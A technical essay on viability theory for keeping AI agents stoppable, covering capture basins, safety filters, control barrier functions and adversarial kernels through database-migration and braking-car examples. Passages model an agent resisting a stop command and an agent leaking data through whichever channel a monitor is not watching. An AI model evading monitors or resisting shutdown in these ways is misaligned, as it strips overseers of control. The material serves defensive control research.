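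A small change to the database example gives it a lake. Suppose that K also requires the service to stay online, and that the operators at H could take it offline for a day to rebuild the old system from a backup. They could relay traffic forever without an outage, but they would risk losing everything if the relay ever failed. Or they could accept the day's outage and then be able to stop safely. Heitzig and colleagues call this the *lake dilemma*, a choice between "uninterrupted desirability and eventual safety".

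Two fictitious types of plant competing for a field illustrate this. Together they must cover more than 65% of the land to ensure a minimum harvest. If people restrict harvesting, the less productive type settles at about 79%, but it sinks to about 52% when they lift the restriction. The more productive type stays at about 79% without any restriction. To switch to it, people have to protect it while harvesting the other type heavily, and for a time the two types together cover too little of the field.

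Another example is a fairground ride shaped like a pendulum, whose passengers get sick if it swings too fast. An engine can hold the ride almost upright, but the ride can't get from there to its safe resting position at the bottom without swinging too fast.

The kernel and the capture basin don't settle the dilemma because both treat any departure from K as unacceptable, so they can't be used to weigh a day offline against the chance that the relay will eventually fail. Keeping an agent in C does prevent it from entering a lake, which is a good reason to enforce C from the start.

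*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2017), a later version of the article with the ducklings, adds a distinction between lakes where people can put off the decision indefinitely and *time-limited* lakes, where one of the options is gone after a deadline. If the backup at H expired after 30 days, the operators would have until then to choose the outage, and after that H would be a backwater.

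The two groups define the regions slightly differently. *Supplement of Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, 2016) notes that the shelter has no counterpart in standard viability theory, which does not single out a default. Kittel and colleagues compute the shelter as a viability kernel with u0 as the only available control. Heitzig's group excludes the edges of the regions so that a sufficiently small disturbance can't push the system out, whereas Kittel and colleagues include them.

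The car's shelter is the set of stationary states under Kittel's definition, but the car has no shelter under Heitzig's, because the slightest push towards the wall would set it rolling, and without friction or a driver it would roll until it hit the wall. An automatic parking brake would give it a shelter under both definitions.

The other difference is what counts as reaching a target. Heitzig and colleagues require that small disturbances can't put the target out of reach, but they also count a target as reachable if the system keeps getting closer without ever arriving. Kittel and colleagues require arrival in finite time and say that the differences usually don't matter in computer estimates. Finite time is the better requirement for wind-down, because a closing procedure that never finishes leaves someone on duty forever, but protection against small disturbances is also worth having.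 The two versions agree when there is a finite list of exactly known states, as in the database example.

### Keeping wind-down possible

An agent can stay in the capture basin C forever, just as it can stay in the kernel, because C is also controlled-invariant. From a state in the shelter S, the default control leads to another state in S. From any other state in C, the first control on a shortest safe route to S leads to a state in C that is one step closer. Every state in C therefore has a control that keeps the system in C. A safety filter, which replaces or blocks actions that would leave a chosen set, requires only this property, so it can enforce either C or the kernel.

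Staying in C keeps wind-down possible but doesn't guarantee that it happens. An agent might switch back and forth forever between two half-finished migrations, even though it could finish either at any time. To wind down, somebody has to choose controls that move the state closer to the shelter at every step.

*Viability and Capturability Properties of Evolutionary Systems* gives a way to check whether a proposed set really is the capture basin. Applied to the shelter, its theorem implies that C is the only set D between S and K that meets two conditions:

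- From every state in D, some sequence of controls reaches S without leaving D.
- From no state in K outside D can any sequence of controls reach D without leaving K.

Only {O, M, N} passes both tests. The set {O, N} leaves out M, which can reach O, and {O, M, N, H} includes H, which can't reach the shelter.

### Stoppable within T steps

The capture basin sets no limit on how long the closing procedure may take, but someone who orders a stop may want it to be over within the hour. We can build the basin up in stages, starting from the shelter:

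C(0) = S

C(n+1) = the states x in K for which some control u gives f(x, u) in C(n)

A state is *stoppable within T steps* if it is in C(T). With T = 0, this kind of stopping is withdrawal, and as T increases, C(T) grows towards the whole of C. In the database example, C(1) is {O, M, N}, and larger values of T add no states. Kittel and colleagues use the same kind of recursion as the one for C(T) to compute capture basins on a grid of states.

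For a car with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, being stoppable within three seconds means travelling at no more than 15 metres per second with enough room to brake. A small T can therefore exclude safe states, such as a car travelling at 20 metres per second a kilometre from the wall, but it never includes a state from which a crash is unavoidable. The finite-horizon kernel errs in the opposite direction, because it includes a car travelling at 20 metres per second only 38 metres from the wall, even though that car is certain to crash.

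Every state in C is in C(T) for some T, but a single T may not work for all of them. Suppose an agent must clear a queue at one item per step before it can rest. Each queue takes a finite time to clear, but if queues can be any length, no deadline covers them all. An organisation that wants a guaranteed deadline should therefore keep the agent in C(T), not just in C. This is possible because C(T) is also controlled-invariant. From any state in C(T) outside the shelter, some control leads to a state that needs at most T − 1 steps.

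### When the sets coincide

If halting is harmless everywhere in K, as researchers who study agents often assume, the shelter is the whole of K and all three sets are equal. In general, the shelter equals its capture basin exactly when no control leads into the shelter from the rest of K. In that case, once the system has left the shelter, no closing procedure can bring it back without harm.

The capture basin C equals the kernel exactly when every endless trajectory in K enters C. If a state is in the kernel but not in C, its safe trajectory can never enter C, because the state could then reach the shelter and would itself be in C. When there are finitely many states, such a trajectory must eventually repeat one, so it is enough to look for loops outside C. In the database example, the only such loop goes from H back to H. The car's two sets are equal because the driver can brake to a halt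 from every state in the kernel.

The two sets also coincide when acting uses up a stock that nobody can replenish. Suppose every control except u0 consumes at least some fixed amount of this stock, such as money or staff time, and the state includes what is left. An endless safe trajectory can then use controls other than u0 only finitely many times. After the last such use, u0 alone keeps the system in K forever, so the system has reached the shelter. Every state in the kernel is therefore in the capture basin, and H is not in the kernel, however large the initial stock. H can remain safe only if the stock is renewed, for instance by customers' fees that cover the cost of relaying their requests.

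## Controlled-invariant sets and safety filters: keeping an agent where it can be stopped

Keeping an agent stoppable requires choosing a set of states and holding the agent inside it. The set can be just part of the kernel or the capture basin, either of which may be too hard to find in full. Suppose the operators in the database example know only one safe procedure, rolling the migration back. They can hold the agent in {O, M} with the rule "wait at O, roll back at M". The set {O, M} is a controlled-invariant subset of K, and every such subset lies inside the kernel, because the kernel is the union of all of them. A controlled-invariant subset with a known control at each state is therefore a *certificate* that proves a safe way to continue exists and provides one.

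Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad (2026), in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics*, take this approach to limit how far a small four-rotor aircraft can tilt. The largest viable set is "often difficult to compute exactly", so they look for the largest ellipsoid in which a simple feedback rule can keep the aircraft despite disturbances up to a given size. A single optimisation finds both the ellipsoid and the rule.

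A smaller set restricts the agent more. An agent held in {O, M} can start the migration any number of times but can never finish it, since N is outside the set. For the car, one certificate is the set s² ≤ ad with the rule "brake at half strength". At 20 metres per second, this keeps the car at least 80 metres from the wall, though 40 would be enough.

A certificate for takeover may not be enough for wind-down, where the rule must bring the system to the shelter from every state in the set. The set {H}, with the rule "relay", is controlled-invariant and lies in K, but the rule never leads to the shelter. One way to prove that a rule reaches the shelter is to list how many steps remain from each state. For example, rolling back from M takes one step.

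### Checking a set at its edge

With finitely many states, we can check each one for a control that keeps the system in the set. When the state varies continuously, we only need to check the set's boundary, as in Nagumo's theorem. The general version of the test uses the *tangent cone*, which Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced independently in the early 1930s, according to *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999).

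Imagine standing in a walled courtyard. The tangent cone at your position is the set of directions in which you could set off without immediately going through a wall. In the middle of the courtyard, it contains every direction. Against a straight wall, it contains half of them, including the two that run along the wall. In a square corner, it contains a quarter. If the wall is curved, a straight step along it takes you slightly outside, but the direction still counts, because halving the step reduces the overshoot to about a quarter. Formally, a velocity v is in the tangent cone of a closed set D at x if

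distance(x + εv, D) / ε

gets arbitrarily close to zero for some sequence of ever smaller steps ε.

Aubin's viability theorem then gives the test for a system with controls:

D is controlled-invariant if and only if, at every point on its edge, some available velocity lies in the tangent cone.

*Uniqueness of solutions to Hamilton-Jacobi equations arising in the Calculus of Variations* lists the conditions. The velocities available at each state must form a compact, convex set. A slight move away from any state must not suddenly enlarge this set, though the set may be larger exactly where it jumps than on either side. For systems without controls, Aubin proves the theorem by building a path from short straight pieces, as a computer simulation would, and adjusting them to keep the path in the set of allowed states.

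We can try this on the car. The edge of K is the wall itself, at d = 0. The velocity of a moving car points through the wall there however hard the driver brakes, since brakes take time to reduce speed. K therefore fails the test. For the kernel, let

h = 2ad − s²,

so that h is zero on the edge and positive inside. If the driver brakes at rate b, then d falls at rate s and s falls at rate b, which gives

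dh/dt = −2as + 2sb = −2s(a − b).

On the edge, this must be at least zero, so b must equal a. The kernel barely passes the test, because full braking moves the state exactly along the edge and any weaker braking moves it out of the kernel.

The car example shows why limits on the controls matter. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) accounts for these limits by intersecting the original safe set with further sets until the available controls can keep the system inside the set that remains.

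### From the edge to the inside

*Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) points out that the edge test is hard to use while a system is running. A controller that checks the car ten times a second will almost never find it exactly on the edge, because the car will leave the set between one check and the next.

A simple fix would be to require dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set, so that the margin h never shrinks. For the car, this would mean braking at full strength whenever it was moving, even a kilometre from the wall. The *control barrier function* inequality is more lenient. It requires that at every state some control satisfies

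dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh for some positive number k.

On the edge, h is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the inequality is the same as Nagumo's condition. Further inside, the margin may shrink, but by no more than k times its current size per second. A system that starts with margin h(0) then satisfies

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−kt),

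which never reaches zero. To see this, note that the rate of change of e^(kt)h is e^(kt)(dh/dt + kh), which the inequality makes non-negative.

For the car, the inequality becomes a minimum braking rate:

b ≥ a − k(2ad − s²)/(2s).

With maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second must brake at least this hard:

| Distance to the wall | Edge test only | k = 1 per second | k = 0.5 per second |
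|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 50 m | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 40 m | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A smaller k makes braking start earlier and build up more gradually. The set is the same in every column, so k affects only how the car approaches its edge.

If an error pushes the system out of the set, h becomes negative and the inequality requires it to rise, which brings the system back if the controls are strong enough. A set smaller than the kernel forbids more states, but it lets the system recover from some errors. A car outside the kernel would have to brake harder than it can, while one just outside the smaller set s² ≤ ad can brake harder than it needs to. At 70 metres and 20 metres per second, with h = ad − s² and k = 1, it only has to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared.

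The inequality need not add any restriction. According to a theorem in *Control Barrier Functions*, if some control law keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, and h is smooth with a non-zero slope along the set's edge, then h satisfies the inequality on the set for some α.

Software agents act in steps, for which Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the version

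h(next state) − h(current state) ≥ −α(h(current state)), with α(r) ≤ r.

If α(r) = r, this only requires the next state to be in the set. If α(r) = r/2, the margin can shrink by at most half in one step. For example, if h is the money an agent has left after setting aside the cost of closing down, the agent can spend at most half of it in one step.

### The best achievable distance to harm

The *safety value function* provides a suitable h for the kernel. Let ℓ(x) measure how far x is from harm, so that it is at least zero in K and negative outside. Then define

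V(x) = max over all control sequences of (min over all times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t))).

V(x) is the closest the system ever comes to harm, as measured by ℓ, when it starts at x and follows the best sequence of controls. The viability kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero. If x is in the kernel, some sequence keeps ℓ at or above zero forever, so V(x) is at least zero. Conversely, if V(x) is at least zero, the best sequence keeps ℓ at or above zero forever, so the system stays in K and x is in the kernel. The converse requires a best sequence to exist, and one always does when there are finitely many states.

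For the car, take ℓ to be the distance d to the wall. The best the driver can do is brake fully, so

V = d − s²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second, V is 60 metres when the wall is 100 metres away and 0 when it is 40 metres away. At 38 metres, V is −2 metres because the car needs two more metres to stop than it has. The barrier function h used above is V multiplied by 2a, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the value function can serve as a barrier function in general. V also measures how much room is left, which kernel membership doesn't. A later section covers how to compute V.

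### How a filter works

A safety filter holds an agent in a chosen set D. It starts with the agent in a state in D and repeats three steps:

1. The agent proposes an action u at the current state x.
2. The filter predicts the next state, f(x, u).
3. If the predicted state is in D, the filter passes the action. Otherwise, it carries out a control that it knows will keep the system in D.

If the prediction is right, the system is in D after every step, whatever the agent proposes, so the filter doesn't need to know how the agent chooses its actions. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses this to build a filter that works with any driving policy. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) suggests filters for conversations, and *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) suggests them for language models that supervise machinery. A later section covers tests on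 language-model agents.

What the filter permits at M depends on the set it enforces:

| Proposed action at M | Next state | {O, M} | Capture basin {O, M, N} | Kernel {O, M, N, H} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | O | pass | pass | pass |
| Finish | N | replace | pass | pass |
| Shortcut | H | replace | replace | pass |
| Wait | X | replace | replace | replace |
| Gamble | P | replace | replace | replace |

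All three filters prevent the loss of the data, but only the filter for the kernel allows the shortcut. An operator who wants to be able to switch everything off should therefore enforce the capture basin.

The filter must be able to replace an action, not just block it. If it only blocks the gamble at M, the agent waits, and waiting loses the data. An agent that kept proposing unsafe actions would in effect apply the default control u0 forever. A filter that only blocks can therefore guarantee safety only in the shelter, so it would have to forbid the agent from starting the migration. To let the agent pass through M, the filter must be able to roll back or finish the migration itself.

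A filter of this kind can also stop the agent. To do so, it overrides every action the agent proposes, including the safe ones, and applies the certificate's controls until the system reaches the shelter.

### Looking for one way out at each step

The *least restrictive* filter lets the agent move anywhere in the kernel and overrides only actions that would take it outside. This requires computing the kernel in advance. *Predictive* filters avoid that computation by searching, at each step, for a single safe plan from the next state.

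Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, describe a safety filter that predicts where a proposed action would lead, then samples and simulates many sequences of further actions from there. If at least one sequence avoids harm and ends in a state where the system can safely remain, the filter passes the action and stores the sequence. If none does, the filter carries out the next action of the stored sequence instead. The rest of that sequence still works because it starts from the system's current state.

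In the experiment with a single robot, every plan had to end with the robot at a standstill. A plan must therefore be long enough to include stopping, so the car at 20 metres per second would need a plan of at least four seconds. The guarantee also requires the filter to find a safe plan at the first step.

In the database example, the agent at O proposes to start the migration. The filter finds that it could roll back from M, so it allows the action and stores rolling back as its plan. If the agent then proposes the gamble, the filter finds no safe plan from P and carries out the stored plan. It would do the same if somebody ordered a stop at M.

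Takeover is unsafe if nobody has a safe policy ready when the agent is stopped. The stored plan solves this problem, provided that something other than the agent keeps it and can carry it out. The guarantee depends on where the plan ends. If every plan ends in the shelter within T steps, the state is always in C(T) and wind-down is possible. If plans may end at H, the filter guarantees only that takeover is possible.

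A predictive filter sometimes intervenes needlessly because it fails to find a safe plan that exists. Park and colleagues limit how often this happens. If 5% of the sequences a filter might sample were safe, 100 independent samples would miss all of them only about 0.6% of the time. Missing a plan reduces the agent's freedom but not its safety, since the filter can still use the stored plan.

### What filtering costs in performance

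Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not make an agent worse than the best safe agent. They consider an agent that learns by trial and error while a filter checks each of its actions, and they make these main assumptions:

- Training always starts inside the largest controlled-invariant safe set, which is the viability kernel when nothing is random.
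- The rules of the environment and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The filter is perfect. It passes every action that is certain to keep the system in this set and replaces every other action with one that does.

Their theorem has three parts. The agent never leaves the safe set during training. A learning method that converges in ordinary environments of this kind also converges with the filter, if its usual technical conditions still hold. And if the agent's policy performs within a small amount ε of the best possible under the filter, then the policy and filter together perform within ε of the best safe policy.

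To prove the last part, suppose the filter at M replaces waiting and the gamble with finishing. An agent choosing among all five actions can then produce exactly the results of the three safe ones. The same is true at every state, so the best choice through the filter is worth as much as the best choice among safe actions. Formally, the two problems have the same Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state by the best available action, and this equation has only one solution.

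The comparison is with the best *safe* policy, so an agent without a filter might earn more on average if the gamble at M were quick and usually harmless. The theorem also requires the filter to use the largest controlled-invariant set. With any other controlled-invariant set, the same argument guarantees only the best performance available within that set. The agent gives up the value of the shortcut if the filter uses the capture basin, and the whole migration if it uses {O, M}.

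Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled robot. In one task, the robot had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside a wall. They compared two imperfect filters, both based on learned estimates of the value function, with two ordinary training methods: one that ended the attempt after a violation, and CPO, which kept the expected number of violations within a set limit.

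One filter relied on the learned estimate alone and made some mistakes, but it allowed fewer violations than either ordinary method. The other also simulated a backup manoeuvre ending in a standstill, and recorded no violations in five training runs of each task. On the goal task, the filtered robots matched the better of the two ordinary methods. On the circle task, the robot with the backup check scored clearly higher than all the others and learned faster, probably because it wasted less time on actions that led into the wall. These results suggest that even imperfect filters can improve safety with little loss of performance, at least in tasks where a robot can stand still.

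An agent trained with a filter may be unsafe without it. If the filter replaces the gamble with finishing, the agent earns the same reward for proposing either, so it has no reason to prefer the safe one. Oh et al. recommend using the same filter in training and deployment. Operators must then never switch the filter off while the agent is running.

### Late intervention, chattering and stalling

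A least restrictive filter does nothing until the last moment, which leaves no time for delays. If it takes half a second to notice the danger and apply the brakes, a car at 20 metres per second travels another 10 metres and needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control machines, therefore lists enough lead time for sensing and switching as a requirement for handing control to a backup. A designer can allow for the delay by including it in the state, enforcing a smaller set, or using a barrier function that acts earlier.

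A filter and an agent can also work against each other. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a policy that ignored its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the repeated overrides made the system *chatter*, or switch rapidly back and forth. Suppose the database agent always proposes the gamble at M, the filter always rolls back, and the agent then restarts the migration. The system would alternate between O and M forever. If the filter finished the migration instead, the loop would end at N. Training with the filter in place also helps, because the agent encounters the loop and can learn to avoid it. Pordal and colleagues reduce abrupt switching by smoothly blending in the backup control as the aircraft nears the edge of its safe set.

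Even without chattering, an agent can stay safe and never get anything done. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a pocket at the side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's own controller steered it toward the goal, and the backup was to retreat to the pocket and wait.

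Kim and colleagues compared three filters over five trials. *Model predictive shielding* allows an action only if the backup would still work one step later, which was a tenth of a second in this comparison. *Backup CBF* uses a barrier function based on an immediate retreat. *Gatekeeper* checks up to ten seconds ahead for any moment when the robot could safely switch to the backup.

| Filter | Time the robot's own controller was in charge | Reached the goal |
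|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes |

The first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Gatekeeper let the robot wait for the obstacle to pass once and then go to the goal, since it could also remain safely there.

Gatekeeper is clearly better at getting the robot to its goal, but it makes the robot harder to stop. It accepts states from which the backup would fail if started immediately and would work only after the robot's own controller has run longer. The robot can still stop safely from such a state, but the plan for doing so begins with the controller's next actions. Switching the controller off and starting the backup at once may therefore cause the collision that the filter was meant to prevent.

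The same could happen in a longer migration with a stretch where rolling back no longer works but finishing does. Gatekeeper would let the agent enter this stretch if its predicted actions led to N. A person who stopped the agent there because they no longer trusted it would have to carry out those actions some other way. Model predictive shielding, with rolling back as its only backup, would never let the agent enter the stretch, so this migration could not finish, but a person could stop the agent and roll back after any step.

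## The discriminating kernel: staying stoppable against an adversary

A safety filter works only if it predicts the next state correctly. The predictions described so far depend only on the current state and the chosen action, but brakes can fade, servers can drop out, and another agent can edit the same file. A *disturbance*, written v, is any influence on the next state that the controller does not choose. If V is the set of possible disturbances, the rule for the next state becomes

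x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), v(t)).

We can require the system to stay safe under every sequence of disturbances that V allows. This is stricter than giving each disturbance a probability, and it needs no probabilities. It amounts to imagining an adversary who chooses v to push the system out of K. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds when disturbances arise by chance, as they do in brakes.

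### Seeing the disturbance or committing first

Once there are two players, it matters who moves first. A *discriminating domain* is a set D in K such that

for every x in D and every v in V, there is a control u with f(x, u, v) in D.

Here the controller sees the current disturbance and then responds. A *leadership domain* is a set D in K such that

for every x in D, there is a control u with f(x, u, v) in D for every v in V.

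Here the controller must commit to an action that works whatever happens next. The *discriminating kernel* and the *leadership kernel* are the largest discriminating domain and the largest leadership domain in K. Like the viability kernel, they exist because a union of domains of one kind is also a domain of that kind.

With finitely many states and actions, elimination finds both kernels. For the discriminating kernel, start with K(0) = K and repeat

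K(n+1) = the states x in K(n) such that, for every v, some u gives f(x, u, v) in K(n).

For the leadership kernel, start with L(0) = K and repeat

L(n+1) = the states x in L(n) such that some u gives f(x, u, v) in L(n) for every v.

The leadership kernel lies inside the discriminating kernel, because a control that works for every v also works for the v that the controller observes. If V includes the case of no disturbance, both kernels lie inside the viability kernel.

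A small example shows that the two can differ. Let the state be a whole number that changes by the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + v(t),

where u and v are each −1 or +1, and let K contain only the number 0. A controller who sees v can choose u = −v and hold the state at 0 forever, so the discriminating kernel is {0}. A controller who has to commit first may choose +1, but then v may also be +1, which takes the state to 2. If the controller chooses −1, v may be −1 too. The state 0 therefore falls in the first round, and the leadership kernel is empty.

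The half-finished migration can have the same problem. Suppose while the agent is at M, either the old database or the new one may be unreachable for a step, but never both. Rolling back and the shortcut need the old database, finishing needs the new one, and if the chosen action fails, the queue overflows and the data are lost. An operator who knows which database is down can use the other, so the discriminating kernel is still {O, M, N, H}. An operator who has to choose without knowing this can lose the data whatever they choose, so the leadership kernel is only {O, N, H}.

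At M, whoever moves second wins. A health check just before acting would let the operator move second, but only if the result stayed true until the action was complete. If a database can drop out after the check, the operator is in effect still moving first.

Most controllers that act in steps are in that position. Wetzlinger and Althoff (2025), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation*, treat it as the practical case, since the controller fixes its input at the start of a step and the disturbance can vary freely for the rest of it. For these controllers, the leadership kernel is the right one to enforce. It is also easier to use, because its safe actions depend only on the state. Liniger and Lygeros note that a safe action in the discriminating kernel also depends on the disturbance, so a rule based on the state alone may not be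 enough.

The other kinds of stopping also have versions with disturbances. After withdrawal, nobody is left to respond, so the shelter becomes an invariance kernel, the set of states from which the default control keeps the system in K under every disturbance. For wind-down, each step of the closing procedure must bring the system closer to the shelter for every disturbance v. If one database may be unreachable, the capture basin is {O, M, N} for an operator who sees which one is down, but only {O, N} for one who doesn't.

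### Reacting without seeing the future

In continuous time, it is harder to specify what information the controller has. Wetzlinger and Althoff define the discriminating kernel as the states from which, for every complete course of the disturbance, some course of controls keeps the system in K. Read literally, this lets the controller choose its controls using the disturbance's whole future course. Suppose an engineer can buy only one spare part today, and one of two machines will break tomorrow. Each possible future has a right purchase, but the engineer can't know today which it is.

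*Non-anticipative strategies* rule out this kind of foresight. Such a strategy assigns a course of controls to each course of the disturbance, and if two disturbances are the same up to some time, their controls must also be the same up to that time. The controller can therefore use the past and present, but not the future. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*, credits the idea to Robert Elliott, Nigel Kalton, Emilio Roxin and Pravin Varaiya.

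The names of these sets don't reliably indicate their definitions. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (2013) describes the discriminating kernel as the states for which "there exists a control" that works for every disturbance. That sounds like the leadership kernel, although the paper adds that one of the two sides uses non-anticipative strategies. Wetzlinger and Althoff found that definitions of related sets varied so much that they included the order of "for all" and "there exists" in the names of their own sets. Anyone who relies on a published kernel for safety should check this order, because the wrong one can make M look safe.

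### When the order stops mattering

Moving second is worth less when the steps are short. In the number example, suppose that each step has length ε and that u and v change the state by ε instead of 1:

x(t+1) = x(t) + ε(u(t) + v(t)).

A controller who commits first can choose −1 at 0 and +1 at −2ε. From 0 the state either stays or moves to −2ε, and from −2ε it either stays or returns to 0. Committing first therefore makes the state deviate from 0 by at most 2ε, which vanishes as the steps get shorter.

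This doesn't work for every system. Suppose an agent can leak data through either of two channels and a monitor can watch only one at a time. Data leaks at one unit per second whenever the agent uses the unwatched channel. A monitor that sees which channel the agent is using can prevent any leak. If the agent sees the monitor's choice first, it always uses the other channel and leaks at the full rate, however often the monitor switches. If the monitor chooses at random, it may halve the average leak, but it doesn't reduce the worst-case leak.

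The mathematician Rufus Isaacs, who founded the theory of *differential games* in the early 1950s by studying pursuit, gave a condition that separates the two cases. In its form for staying inside a set, it requires that at every state x and for every direction p,

max over v of (min over u of ⟨f(x, u, v), p⟩) = min over u of (max over v of ⟨f(x, u, v), p⟩).

The function f is the velocity, and the angle brackets measure how fast the system moves in direction p. The controller chooses after seeing v on the left side and before seeing it on the right. For the leak, with p pointing towards more leaked data, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, so the condition fails.

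The condition holds whenever the velocity is a sum of one part that depends on u and another that depends on v, as in the number example. Each side then minimises or maximises its own part, so the order makes no difference. Bernhard points out that pursuit games meet the condition, since each player's controls move only that player.

*Unique ergodicity of deterministic zero-sum differential games* (Hochart, 2019) gives the general result for games in which one player tries to keep a cost low and the other tries to raise it. The first player never does better by committing first, and under Isaacs's condition the order of commitment does not change the value. This is reassuring for cars and aircraft but less useful for software agents, which can take large steps, such as deleting a database with a single command.

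### Ursula and Victor

In the 1990s the French mathematician Pierre Cardaliaguet worked out what happens on both sides of the kernel's edge. Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game With One Target and Two Players*, calls his players Ursula and Victor. Ursula wants the system to reach a target, and Victor wants to keep it away forever. If the target is everything outside K, Victor is the controller and Ursula the adversary. (In the paper, Ursula chooses u and Victor chooses v, the reverse of the letters used here.)

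Each player has a *victory domain*. Victor's contains the states from which some non-anticipative strategy keeps the system in K whatever Ursula does. Ursula's contains the states from which some strategy of hers takes the system at least a certain distance into the target by a certain time, whatever Victor does. Cardaliaguet proved, under Isaacs's condition and some technical assumptions, that

Victor's victory domain is the discriminating kernel of K, and Ursula's is the rest of K.

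From every state, one of the two players can win. Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre (1994) prove the corresponding result in discrete time in *Some algorithms for differential games with two players and one target*. If the elimination removes a state in round n, then by the definition of the recursion, there is a disturbance for which every reply leads either out of K or to a state removed in an earlier round. Ursula uses this disturbance, then does the same at the next state. The round number falls at every step, so the system leaves K within n steps, even though Victor sees each of her moves before he replies.

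The discriminating kernel also has a geometric description. A closed set D is a discriminating domain exactly when, at every point on its edge and for every direction p that points straight out of D there,

max over v of (min over u of ⟨f(x, u, v), p⟩) ≤ 0.

In other words, whatever control Ursula chooses, Victor can reply with one that stops the system from moving outwards. This is Nagumo's condition with two players. Cardaliaguet shows that an equivalent test is to fix v at each possible value in turn and check that the same set D is a viability domain every time.

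Cardaliaguet proves that if Ursula instead sees Victor's choices, Victor can still keep the system as close as he likes to a discriminating domain for as long as he likes, though perhaps not exactly inside it. The number example with short steps behaves this way. An operator who uses this result should leave a small margin between the set and any real harm.

Where the edge of the kernel lies inside K, it is *semi-permeable*, meaning that Victor can prevent the system from leaving the kernel and Ursula can prevent it from entering. Where the edge is smooth, the maximum above is zero, so if both play their best, the system moves along the edge. Isaacs had used such surfaces to separate the states where the pursuer wins from those where the evader escapes. Cardaliaguet showed that a version of the result holds even where the edge has corners. If the system starts on the edge, Ursula can keep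 it as near the edge as she likes for some time, even if Victor uses a winning strategy. An operator who lets the system reach the edge may therefore be unable to regain a safety margin.

These results depend on letting Ursula change her behaviour abruptly. In a companion paper, *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target* (1994), Cardaliaguet gives an example in which the system has to stay inside a strip. Victor has more influence early on and Ursula has more later, when the system also starts to drift away from the middle. Ursula wins from every state if she can switch instantly between pushing left and right. If her push has to vary continuously with the state, there are starting states from which neither player can be sure of winning, unless Victor knows how Ursula will play later. An analysis that assumes an agent will behave smoothly can therefore miss ways for it to cause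 harm, and I see no reason why a software agent's choices should vary smoothly with anything.

### A car with unreliable brakes

Suppose the brakes of the car from earlier may lose up to 1 metre per second squared of their strength, by an amount that can change at any moment. The driver asks for 5 and gets something between 4 and 5. The worst case is a constant loss of 1, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 400/8 = 50 metres to stop instead of 40. In general, if the maximum braking is a and the brakes may lose up to w, where w is less than a, the discriminating kernel is the set of states with

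s² ≤ 2(a − w)d.

Full braking is the best response to every loss, so knowing the current loss doesn't help the driver, and the leadership kernel equals the discriminating kernel.

The car also illustrates the semi-permeable edge. Let h = 2(a − w)d − s², which is zero on the edge and positive inside. If the driver asks for b and the brakes lose v,

dh/dt = 2s((b − v) − (a − w)).

If the driver brakes fully (b = a), this expression equals 2s(w − v), which is never negative, so no loss can push the car out of the kernel. If the brakes lose the full w, the expression equals 2s(b − a), which is never positive, so no driver can bring the car in from outside. When both happen, h stays at zero and the car follows the edge until it stops at the wall.

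A car 45 metres from the wall is outside this kernel but inside the viability kernel. It stops in time if the brakes work perfectly, but hits the wall at about 6.3 metres per second if they lose the full 1 metre per second squared of deceleration. A state outside the discriminating kernel may still turn out to be safe, but nobody can guarantee it, whereas a state outside the viability kernel leads to harm even without disturbances.

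### The agent as the adversary

The agent itself is one of the influences that people don't control when they stop it. A stop command takes time to arrive and take effect. Until then, the agent can finish the command it is running, start the next one, or react to learning that somebody wants to stop it. Treating the agent as an adversary during this interval doesn't imply that it is hostile, because the same guarantee covers an agent that resists and one that hasn't yet received the message.

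Suppose an agent is driving the car at 20 metres per second, the stop command takes one second to work, and the agent may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared in the meantime. In the worst case, the car covers 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 metres during the delay and reaches 23 metres per second. Full braking from that speed takes another 23²/10 = 52.9 metres. The car must therefore be at least 74.4 metres from the wall when somebody issues the command.

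| Assumption, at 20 metres per second | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Immediate stop, perfect brakes | 40 m |
| Immediate stop, brakes may lose 1 m/s² | 50 m |
| One-second delay, agent keeps its speed | 60 m |
| One-second delay, agent may accelerate at 3 m/s² | 74.4 m |
| The same delay and acceleration, and brakes may lose 1 m/s² | 87.6 m |

Even a stationary car needs 2.4 metres of room while the agent is on, because in one second the agent can move it 1.5 metres and bring it to 3 metres per second, and braking takes another 0.9 metres. A car parked 2 metres from the wall is in the shelter, so it is safe if the agent is already off. But if the agent is still on, a stop command may come too late.

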